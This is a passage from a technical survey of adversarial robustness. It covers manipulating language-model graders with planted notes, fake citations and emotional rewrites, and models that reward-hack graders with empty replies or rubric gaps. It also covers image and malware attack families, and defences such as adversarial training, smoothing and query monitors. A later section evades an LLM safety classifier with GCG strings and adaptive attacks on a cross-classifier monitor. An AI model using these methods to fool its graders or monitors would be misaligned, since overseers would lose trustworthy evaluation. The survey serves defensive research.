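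The note's effect on smaller and more specialised graders varied widely. It reversed 77.3% of correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B. Among 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text, the figure ranged from 0% to 49.0%. Subramanian wrote the notes in advance and didn't adapt them to each grader, so an attacker who tailored them would probably do better against every grader.

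The large models still had strong ordinary biases. Fake citations changed about 30% of their verdicts, and rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91%. Two of the same models, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, compared the rewrites with the originals, and both judged that at least 83% of the rewrites in each tone kept the substance. People might prefer a calm answer too, so not every change is a mistake, but the instructions put correctness first. On difficult questions, swapping the order of the two answers changed 29.3% of Haiku's verdicts and at most 2.6% of the verdicts of models that reasoned before answering. An attacker who controls only one answer can add citations to it but can't choose its position.

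### Models that learn to please a flawed grader

Zhao and colleagues discovered by accident that a language-model grader can reward empty replies. A model they were training had stopped solving problems and was writing only short stock openings, which its grader kept rewarding.

Li, Wu and Liu measured how often a language-model grader wrongly rewards answers from a model in training. They trained a small model on mathematics problems ten times, with Qwen3-30B as the grader, and never showed the model any attack. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and the grader wrongly rewarded 655 of them on average. In five of the ten runs it wrongly rewarded at least 200. Most of the wrongly rewarded answers were empty.

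The failure is less obvious with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. Among the criteria that the grader had only just begun to credit, they measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error was crediting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

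The weaker grader's mistakes also harmed the model. The model's score on a separate medical test peaked after 200 training steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, even though the scores the grader gave it had kept rising.

### Remedies for graders

Retraining the grader on bad answers has given the best results against empty replies. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 0.1% of the empty replies and graded ordinary answers with 94.5% accuracy. Li, Wu and Liu retrained Qwen3-30B on their strings and repeated the ten training runs. The average number of wrongly rewarded answers fell from 655 to 42, and no run reached 200.

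The variety of the training examples matters more than their number. Training Omni-Judge on 265 strings without balancing the different kinds left its false acceptance rate on unfamiliar strings at 32.3%, slightly higher than before. Giving equal weight to nine kinds of string reduced the rate to 10.0%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that similar training made reward models more robust without making them less effective.

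Changing what the grader sees can also help. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the reply and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. A reference answer can also reduce bias when nobody is trying to manipulate the grader. In Subramanian's tests, the decision model Jev lost 12.9 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and asking it only whether each answer agreed with a reference almost eliminated the loss. But the graders that accepted empty replies had reference answers too, so a reference doesn't prevent deliberate manipulation.

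Asking graders for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote had inconsistent effects. On general-knowledge questions, it reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances from 51.4% to 5.3%. On school arithmetic, it raised that model's false acceptances from 87.6% to 95.5% and those of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Li, Filippov and colleagues compared two defences against manipulative instructions in student answers: warning the grader, and screening the answers with a separate model, PIGuard. Invented examples still raised marks in 40% to 84% of cases with the warning, depending on the grader, and in 15% to 23% with PIGuard. The PIGuard figures assume that a school can restore the original mark whenever an answer is flagged.

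Simple filters and corrections did worse. Zheng and colleagues kept the grading form secret and released only paraphrased versions, but with Llama-3-8B as the grader, text developed on those versions still won 92.1% of comparisons. A filter for unusually unpredictable text failed to detect the cheating text they had written by hand. Subtracting the estimated effect of length and formatting hardly changed the scores that Yang and colleagues had inflated.

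For training with rubrics, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't exploit the same ones every time. This improved a stronger grader's scores on unfamiliar questions. But a stronger grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the stronger grader was used in training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded coverage.

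## Which families of attack cause the largest measured loss?

The losses in the previous sections were measured on different models and inputs and under different limits, so differences between them reflect the tests more than the attacks. A fair ranking requires testing every attack on the same model and inputs, with the same perturbation budget and the same allowance of queries or computation. Few studies do this, and nearly all of them concern image classifiers. In those studies, attackers who have the model's weights cause by far the largest loss when the limit on pixel changes is tight. Attackers without the weights can also remove most of a network's accuracy if the limit is loose or absent.

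### Gradient attacks with equal computation

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, then tested the better ones on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use a combined total of at most 2,000 ordinary network runs and gradient computations per image. This limit affects the ranking because slow methods such as the Carlini-Wagner attack had to run for far fewer steps than usual.

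For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. Together, these changes give the accuracy curve of an ideal combination of all the attacks. The score of a single attack, called its optimality, compares its own curve with that one:

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area under the attack's accuracy curve and A* is the area under the combination's curve, both measured up to the budget at which the combination brings accuracy to zero. B is that budget multiplied by the clean accuracy, which is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. If clean accuracy is 90% and the combination lowers it in a straight line to zero at 10/255, an attack that needs a 25% larger change on every image than the combination does has an optimality of 80%. A score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack did better on any image.

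The leading attack depended on the norm. Under L0, which counts the changed values, σ-zero led with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Under L2, DDN led; it adjusts the size of the change separately from its direction. Under L∞, the targeted version of automatic PGD that AutoAttack uses led with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, while single-step FGSM scored only about 63% on CIFAR-10. Under L1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 and automatic PGD on ImageNet. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the first-placed ones uses a fixed step size.

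Results often differed more between versions of one attack than between different attacks. The gap between 90.9% and 26% for automatic PGD, mentioned earlier, arose under an L1 budget. The weaker version started from five random points instead of one and used up its allowance before it could try smaller changes. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code for automatic PGD scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, probably because the original used cross-entropy and the other used the DLR loss. The five leading attacks in that test scored within about 2 points of one another.

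An attack that does well on average can still do poorly on a particular network. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three L1 attacks on the same networks. On a small CIFAR-10 network, automatic PGD succeeded on 96.04% of images, FMN on 95.98%, and SLIDE on 90.80%. On an ImageNet transformer, automatic PGD came last with 63.50%, behind SLIDE with 71.12% and FMN with 76.00%. Also limiting how much any single colour value could change raised automatic PGD's success rate on the transformer to 67.25%. An extra restriction can't create new adversarial inputs, so the search without it must have missed some.

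### Gradients against random search

AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares gradient attacks with random search when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 20 pixels, σ-zero reduced accuracy to between 18.8% and 37.1%, while a combination of two gradient attacks and one random search reduced it to between 4.7% and 13.7%. Part of the difference arises because σ-zero searches for the smallest successful change rather than the most effective use of 20 pixels.

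Neither gradient-based attacks nor random search caused the largest loss of accuracy in every case. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two robust networks after 10,000 steps of each attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network, 20 pixels | ImageNet transformer, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two gradient attacks | 80.5 | 30.5 |
| Random search | 61.4 | 40.3 |
| Gradient proposes, loss decides | 58.0 | 26.4 |

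Random search did much better than the gradient attack on the CIFAR-10 network, although each of its steps needs only about a third of the computation. That network had been trained on adversarial inputs made by the same gradient attack, and its gradients had become misleading, so the pixels they ranked highest tended to be poor choices. The gradient's predictions were also unreliable on other networks, because turning a pixel from black to white is a large change. The third attack uses the gradient to suggest pixels but keeps a change only if it improves the loss. Without that check, the attack left networks with 9 to 29 points more accuracy.

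### How much access is worth

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attackers with different levels of access on the same adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows the success rates (%) against a standard ResNet-50 and Swin-L, a large transformer with one of the best defences.

| Attack | Access | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
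| AutoAttack | Weights | 43.84 | 25.98 |
| Square | Scores | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| LGV | Substitute only | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 2.83 | 1.26 |

AutoAttack should rank highest because it includes Square. An attacker using AutoAttack with access to the model's weights succeeded almost three times as often as one with access to its scores, and 15 times as often as one with only a substitute model.

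The last three attacks work well against an ordinary ResNet-50. With the same budget, LGV and TREMBA each succeeded on 90% of images and BASES on 81%. They failed on the robust networks largely because their substitutes were ordinary networks, whose gradients point in different directions. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust substitutes, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square's. The same substitutes reduced its success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81% to 18%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target was trained to be robust may therefore choose the wrong kind of substitute.

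### Eleven networks without a pixel limit

Transfer attacks look much stronger in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026), which used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and eleven networks: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers. Many of the attacks used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. These attacks turned a photograph partly into noise and altered the generator's internal representation of the picture while it rebuilt it. The result had to look natural but didn't have to stay within a fixed distance of the original pixels.

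| Attack | What it changes | Queries per image, at most | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 89.4% |
| NCF | Colours | 0 | 58.4% |
| S²I-FGSM | Pixels | 0 | 41.9% |
| APA-GC | Generator's code | 0 | 17.7% |
| ZOsignSGD | Generator's code | 360 | 21.3% |
| ZOsignSGD | Generator's code | 720 | 12.1% |
| Square | Generator's code | 720 | 24.1% |

APA-GC was the strongest transfer attack. With 720 queries, four of the six score-based searches beat it, leaving between 12.1% and 16.7%. With 360 queries, none of them did in their basic form, so which family is stronger depends on the number of queries allowed. The comparison is also uneven because the figures for transfer attacks are averages over many substitutes, and an attacker who picked a good one would do better.

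The order changed between networks as well. On ResNet-50, APA-GC left 12.8% and Square 24.0%, but on the larger MLP-Mixer, APA-GC left 19.5% and Square 9.4%. Square also lost its usual advantage over gradient estimation, perhaps because square-shaped changes suit pixels better than a generator's internal code. SimBA, which changes one value at a time, left 70.8%.

Attackers who saw only labels did worse. A version of HopSkipJump left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for ZOsignSGD. The attack then used another 6,840 queries to bring each picture closer to the original. This raised accuracy to 45.2%, because many pictures ended up so near the decision boundary that saving them as ordinary image files restored the correct label.

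These results are consistent with the ones for robust networks because the limits differ so much. Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained networks, and APA-GC cut their average accuracy from 83.2% to 16.5%. Training against small pixel changes gave them hardly any protection from an attack that doesn't limit pixel distance. Some of the measured loss may not be genuine, though. The researchers checked image quality with FID, which compares a whole collection of pictures with real photographs, so it can't establish whether each altered picture still shows the original object. FID (lower is better) was 57.8 for the unaltered pictures, 59.6 for ZOsignSGD and 72.0 for APA-GC.

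### Kinds of change

Comparing an L∞ attack with an L2 attack requires some way to match their budgets. According to *Frame the adversary* (2026), researchers commonly choose budgets so that the two sets of allowed changes have equal volume. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows the same volume of changes as an L2 limit of about 0.84, well above the usual 0.5. However, sets of equal volume aren't necessarily equally visible, and the rule doesn't help set a budget for changes of colour or shape.

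In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) gave each attack its own standard of difficulty. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The attacks included L1, L2 and L∞ changes, recolouring, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, and two spatial attacks, which move pixels instead of changing their colours. For each attack and strength, the researchers trained a small specialist network to resist it, then scored the tested network's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. If the specialist keeps 50% accuracy and the tested network keeps 20%, the score is 40.

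The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Spatial attacks were the hardest to defend against. No network averaged more than 38.48 against elastic attacks, which warp the picture smoothly, or more than 50.35 against StAdv, which shifts pixels individually. The score compares a network with what specialised training can achieve, so these low scores don't prove that spatial attacks leave the lowest accuracy.

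The worst-case results were far lower. When Dai and colleagues scored each network only on the combination of attack and strength that lowered its accuracy most, no network was more than 3.3% accurate. Random guessing among the ten categories would give 10%.

### Why protection against one kind of change fails on another

In a linear classifier, increasing robustness under one norm can reduce it under another. As shown earlier, the largest shift in the score under an L∞ budget of ε is ε Σ |wᵢ|. Under an L1 budget of ε, the best attack puts the entire change on an input with the largest absolute weight, so the largest shift is ε × max |wᵢ|.

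The earlier classifier has 10,000 weights of size 0.01. Another classifier could use only 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. An L2 attack of a given size would move both scores equally far, because both sets of weights have an L2 norm of 1.

| Budget | Shift with 10,000 small weights | Shift with 100 large weights |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| L1 of 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Relying on fewer inputs makes the second classifier ten times as resistant to the L∞ attack and ten times as sensitive to the L1 attack. Deep networks are more complicated, but they fail in similar ways. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests five CIFAR-10 networks hardened against L∞ changes. Its combined method reduced their accuracy to between 3.1% and 8.5% by changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. A network trained on few-pixel attacks kept 34.8% accuracy.

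Spatial attacks get around L∞ training because they can change pixel values by far more than the eight brightness steps the training covered. Moving the edge of a black shape on a white background by one pixel changes the values along that edge by 255 steps.

Designers can't train against every attack, since some don't exist yet. Dai and colleagues call an attack unforeseen if the designer had no information about it during training. Better protection against known attacks sometimes made unforeseen ones more damaging. For networks trained on a measure of visual similarity, a million extra synthetic pictures improved scores against most attacks but lowered them considerably against StAdv and recolouring. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks.

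### The families compared

The table gives the largest loss for each family in the tests above. Only rows with the same target and limit are directly comparable.

| Family | Access needed | Cost per image | Largest comparable loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient attacks | Weights | Many runs and gradients | 43.84% success | Robust ResNet-50, L∞ 4/255 |
| Score-based search | Scores | Many queries | 16.05% success | Robust ResNet-50, L∞ 4/255 |
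| Decision-based search | Labels | Many queries | 4.29% success | Robust ResNet-50, L∞ 4/255 |
| Transfer | Substitute | No queries | 2.92% success | Robust ResNet-50, L∞ 4/255, ordinary substitute |
| Transfer with queries | Substitutes and outputs | Many queries | 12.55% success | Robust Swin-L, L∞ 4/255, robust substitutes |
| Score-based search through a generator | Scores | Up to 720 queries | Accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1% | Eleven networks, no pixel limit |
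| Transfer through a generator | Substitute | No queries | Accuracy from 89.4% to 17.7% | Eleven networks, no pixel limit |
| Few-pixel attack guided by gradients | Weights | Up to 10,000 steps | Accuracy down to 3.1% | Robust CIFAR-10 network, 20 pixels |

This order doesn't carry over to malware or text. Trial and error was enough to defeat EMBER, which has no useful gradient, and the most damaging change to a text varied from one detector to the next. There is also no common measure of how much an attack changes its input, so 20 changed pixels can't be equated with a megabyte of unused content in a program or with a paraphrased essay.

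## What reduces the loss, and what does that cost?

Most of the robust image classifiers in this report get their robustness from adversarial training, which makes the score harder to manipulate. Other defences come with a proof of robustness, limit what an attacker can learn from the system, or try to detect attacks.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training inputs small. Mądry and colleagues set a harder goal, which is to make the loss small even after an attacker has changed every input in the most harmful way the budget ε allows:

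minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender the outer one. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. Keep the weights fixed and attack each input, usually with PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss, then move on to the next batch.

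The two-input logistic model from earlier sections has weights (2, −1). With a budget of 0.3, the worst change turns the input (0.6, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.7), where the logit is −0.1 and the label is wrong. One training step on the altered input, with a learning rate of 1 and the constant left at zero, changes the weights to about (2.16, −0.63) and raises the logit at (0.3, 0.7) to +0.2. This is still the worst point within the budget, so no permitted change to the original input can now flip the label.

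Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. Ordinary training computes one gradient per input at each step, to adjust the weights. Training against a ten-step attack computes ten more to alter the input. A single-step attack needs one more, but the network may then learn to resist only that attack, as happened in Pan's experiment.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Networks trained this way make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Papers on robust networks seldom show how many more, because they rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel collected these figures for the 186 networks in his July 2026 survey. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, in percentage points, compared with three kinds of ordinary network.

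| Pictures and budget | Same or similar design | Same design only | Best of any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

A 7.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 means the error rate on ordinary pictures rises from about 5% to 12.5%. A few robust networks outperformed their ordinary counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points.

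The first column is the least certain. For about half of the networks, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary version, so Bunzel used a related design instead. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of the 38 comparisons use exactly the same design, and the gap for those ten is 3.5 points smaller. Other features probably make the gap look too small. About a quarter of the CIFAR networks trained with an L∞ budget used extra data, which tends to raise clean accuracy. The ImageNet comparison also uses ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although better versions exist.

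Newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. But the ten most robust networks on each benchmark still trail the best ordinary network by 5.7 to 21.2 points on average, depending on the benchmark.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues concluding that the trade-off is inherent and doesn't result from poor training. Suppose, in a simplified example, that one strong feature points to the correct label for 90% of inputs, and no permitted change can alter it. Many weak features together always point to the correct label, but an attacker can reverse them. A classifier that follows the weak features is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong under attack, while one that follows the strong feature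 is right 90% of the time in both cases. An attacked input on which the strong feature is right looks the same as an ordinary input on which it is wrong, so no classifier can label both correctly.

The argument proves that a trade-off exists for data of this kind. Whether it applies to photographs depends on how much of their useful information is fragile. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that some of it is. But the best CIFAR-10 network is still well below the human accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for attacked pictures, so current networks seem to be some way from any limit set by the pictures themselves.

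In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the loss to how adversarial training treats pictures near the decision boundary. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 and identified the correctly classified pictures that a tenth of that budget could flip. Reducing the changes to these pictures during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other pictures made the network much less robust. The researchers conclude that the network learns little from full-strength changes to borderline pictures, and that these changes make its boundary needlessly complicated.

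Wang and colleagues' method uses smaller changes for borderline pictures and adds a second training goal. It makes two randomly modified versions of a picture, attacks both, and blends the results. The second goal is for the network's output for this blend to match its outputs for the two versions before the attack, blended in the same proportions. On three collections of small pictures, they report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than 14 earlier methods achieved. This is evidence that standard adversarial training reduces accuracy more than it has to, though a better balance can still involve a trade-off.

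Another option is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one, though the operator then has to run both. Of the 98 networks in Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 comparison, one such hybrid, MixedNUTS, came closest to the best ordinary network, with a gap of 4.3 points.

### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where PGD failed. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the decision on a particular input. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, provides such a proof for almost any classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label as its decision.

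The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The decision then can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

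The proof works because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap. For any classifier, moving the input by a distance d can't lower the probability of the leading label below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves that probability at 61% or more. At 0.64, the lower bound falls to 50%, and the runner-up could become equally likely.

More noise enlarges the radius only if the classifier still labels the noisy copies consistently enough. If doubling σ to 1 lowers pA to 0.7 and raises pB to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.52. The system also has to estimate these probabilities by running the classifier many times. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100 runs can establish only that pA is at least 0.933, with 99.9% confidence. With σ at 0.5, this limits the radius to 0.75. Ten thousand runs raise the limit to 1.6.

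A radius of 0.64 covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 but not the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.7. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same radius guarantees protection against changes of less than half a brightness step when the attacker can change every value, whereas the standard ImageNet budget is four steps.

Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right with a large enough certificate, cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy under attack at the same budget. The two can be close, as they were for the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, though it used a different certification method. When they are far apart, either the attack or the proof could be too weak.

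### A malware detector that is robust by construction

Certificates that cover only small changes do little against malware authors, who can add a megabyte of unused content to a file. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, limit the kind of change they consider rather than its size. They assume that an attacker without the malware's source code can easily add things to a program but can't easily remove them.

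Their detector uses 40 features that such an attacker can only increase, including the number of sections and the number of imported functions. Its score is also monotonic, meaning that it never falls when a feature rises, so adding content cannot make a malicious file look less malicious. In EMBER, an attacker can decrease many of the features because they are proportions. For example, adding other byte values lowers the share of a given one.

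The researchers attacked 200 correctly detected malware files with eight attack programs, giving each program 60 seconds per file. The table gives the results, in per cent, for gradient-boosted trees, a common type of detector.

| Features | Score | AUC | Files that no attack got past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Unrestricted | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| EMBER | Monotonic | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| 40 chosen features | Unrestricted | 92.3 | 99.0 |
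| 40 chosen features | Monotonic | 76.2 | 100 |

The proof applies only to the last row, where AUC is 21 points lower than for the unprotected detector. A monotonic neural network with the same features had an even lower AUC, 69.0%. Most of the measured robustness came from the choice of features. Making the score monotonic as well stopped the last 1% of successful attacks but lowered AUC by another 16 points. With EMBER's features, a monotonic score gave no protection.

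Detectors without the proof lost much less detection performance. Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 1,033 examples of altered malware, and these detectors stopped about 95% of attacks with no loss of AUC. Another detector, which used only the EMBER features that had never decreased in those examples, stopped every attack and had an AUC of 95.2%. However, the training examples and the test attacks came from the same software package, and none of the attacks was designed to beat these defences. The proof also depends on its assumption about the attacker, which a malware author who has the source code can break by removing imported functions.

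Robust detectors may not always need to have such a low AUC. The researchers prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably transformed features. For example, an attacker who replaces one system function with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second, but leaves their sum unchanged. Their program ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attack on 96.0% of files, but its robustness is not guaranteed.

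### Withholding scores and watching queries

An operator who can't change the model can still make score-based attacks harder by rounding the scores, adding noise to them or returning only a label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes rounding and noise as easy defences but doesn't test them. In the comparison by Djilani and colleagues, an attack using only labels succeeded about a quarter as often against a robust ResNet-50 as one using scores. Hiding the scores can therefore reduce the loss considerably when the attacker's budget is tight, but it does nothing against transfer attacks, and honest users lose a useful measure of confidence. Distorting the scores is less dependable, since an attack designed for one such defence largely defeated it.

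Query monitoring looks for the long series of similar inputs that most black-box attacks send. An older monitor, Blacklight, stores short fingerprints of each picture and raises an alarm when a new picture shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one. This can cause false alarms, because ordinary pictures can also be alike, especially successive frames from a security camera.

Lee and colleagues add a second check to reduce these false alarms. Their first stage groups similar pictures, using random rounding to make the fingerprints harder to predict. The second stage tests whether the model's scores for a group are correlated from one query to the next, as they should be if someone is using each answer to choose the next query. The table gives average percentages over five attacks, on a mixture of attack queries, ordinary pictures and camera frames.

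| Monitor | CIFAR-10, TPR | CIFAR-10, FPR | ImageNet, TPR | ImageNet, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Two-stage monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

The paper defines its false positive rate inconsistently, once as the share of harmless queries that raise an alarm and once as the share of alarms that are false. This makes it hard to tell how much work the 6% rate would create. Processing 30,000 ImageNet queries takes only about two and a half minutes on an ordinary processor.

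The researchers also tried an adaptive attack called OARS, which probes the monitor to find out how much random noise it must add to each query to avoid an alarm. The attacker could make up to 50,000 queries per image. OARS succeeded against Blacklight on 35% or 55% of ImageNet images, depending on the underlying attack. It never succeeded against the new monitor, but the test used only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. The test covered only the first stage, so it is unknown how well the second would withstand an attacker who tries to disguise the trend in the scores.

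The monitor detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, early enough to stop an attack that needs thousands. But the Square attack sometimes needs only one query, and a transfer attack needs none.

### Comparing several classifiers

An attack that changes one classifier's scores often has little effect on another's, so a large difference between their scores can reveal the attack. Monitoring only the attacked classifier is less useful, because its scores look normal when the attack works. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, inserted 22 adversarial prompts into a stream of harmless ones and monitored the overall distribution of scores. The monitor on the attacked classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

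To test the comparison between classifiers, Leong attacked a version of the language model DeBERTa trained to recognise harmful prompts. Leong added a string optimised with GCG to each of 100 prompts, and 49 of them then scored as safe. A second classifier, Llama Guard, scored the same prompts, and the system flagged any prompt whose two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of unaltered inputs. It flagged 75.5% of the 49 attacks, with a 95% interval of 62% to 85%. When Leong replaced the optimised strings with random ones of the same length, it flagged 12.2%, so it wasn't simply detecting gibberish.

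Comparing DeBERTa with another classifier, Text-Moderation, flagged 93.9% of the attacks, and using both comparisons flagged 98%. But an operator who acts on an alarm from either comparison also gets the false alarms of both. If each flags 5% of ordinary inputs, together they could flag up to 10%. The check also fails when both classifiers make the same mistake.

In a separate trial with two commercial language models, adding the second model raised the cost of 1,000 queries from about 2 cents to 24 cents. The median delay rose from 0.7 to 1.8 seconds when the models ran one after the other.

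Leong also tested two closely related versions of DeBERTa against adaptive attackers who had the weights of both classifiers. An attacker who tried to lower both scores got both below the threshold on 11 of 20 prompts, but some of those prompts had scored as safe from the start. The attack succeeded on six of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had originally flagged as harmful.

A second adaptive attacker lowered the target's score, s₁, while keeping it close to the other classifier's score, s₂, by minimising

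s₁ + λ(s₂ − s₁)²

With λ set to 2, this attack failed to get the target's score below the threshold of 0.5 on 14 of 20 prompts. The formula explains most of these failures. If s₂ stays at 1, the expression is smallest when s₁ is 0.75, because lowering s₁ further increases the penalty for disagreement by more than it reduces the score. In nine of the 14 cases, the score settled near 0.75. The attacker's choice of formula therefore stopped the attack, and a different formula might avoid this problem. On another pair of classifiers, the same attack failed on only three of ten prompts. The 75.5% is a fair estimate for attackers who ignore the second classifier, but not for those who can optimise against it.

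### Why statistical guarantees lapse

Some detectors come with a statistical guarantee about their errors. Conformal novelty detection, for example, looks for unusual items such as fraudulent transactions and promises to limit the expected share of its alarms that are false. It sets aside a calibration set of normal items and computes a p-value for each new item:

p = (1 + number of calibration items with a higher score) / (1 + number of calibration items)

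An item has a small p-value when few normal items look as unusual as it does. To keep false discoveries to 10% of the items flagged among 1,000 new ones, the method flags the k items with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k / 1,000. It can flag 100 items if the 100th smallest p-value is no more than 1%. If 900 items are normal, about nine should have p-values that low by chance, so about 9% of the flagged items would be false discoveries.

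The calculation assumes that normal test items and calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change any probabilities. An attacker who alters normal items to look unusual breaks this assumption. If the alarms consist of 200 altered items and 100 genuine novelties, two-thirds are false, and the calibration set contains no evidence of this.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on four public datasets, including credit-card transactions. Each test had 900 normal items and 100 novelties. The attacker saw only which items the detector had flagged, trained a substitute on those labels, and altered 200 unflagged items with one of two decision-based attacks. The average share of false discoveries rose from 1–8% to 45–70%, against a target of 10%.

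One of the attacks on the credit-card data also raised the share of frauds caught, from 78% to 95%. An operator who checked only that figure would have thought the detector had improved.

The damage depends on how many items the attacker can alter. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit for an attacker who knows which items are normal:

expected share of false discoveries ≤ α × (m₀ − a)/m + a × E[1/R]

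Here α is the target, m the number of test items, m₀ the number of normal ones, a the number altered and R the number flagged, set to 1 if none are. The first term covers the items the attacker leaves alone, for which the guarantee still holds. The second grows with every altered item. When the attacker altered only ten items, the measured shares stayed between 7% and 10%, within the target.

The researchers tested a related method with a stricter guarantee, using a correction meant to make its p-values reliable for the particular calibration set in use. The share of false discoveries still rose to between 41% and 69%, because the correction allows for an unlucky calibration set, not for deliberate changes to the test items. They suggest adversarial training and randomised smoothing as possible remedies, but tested neither.
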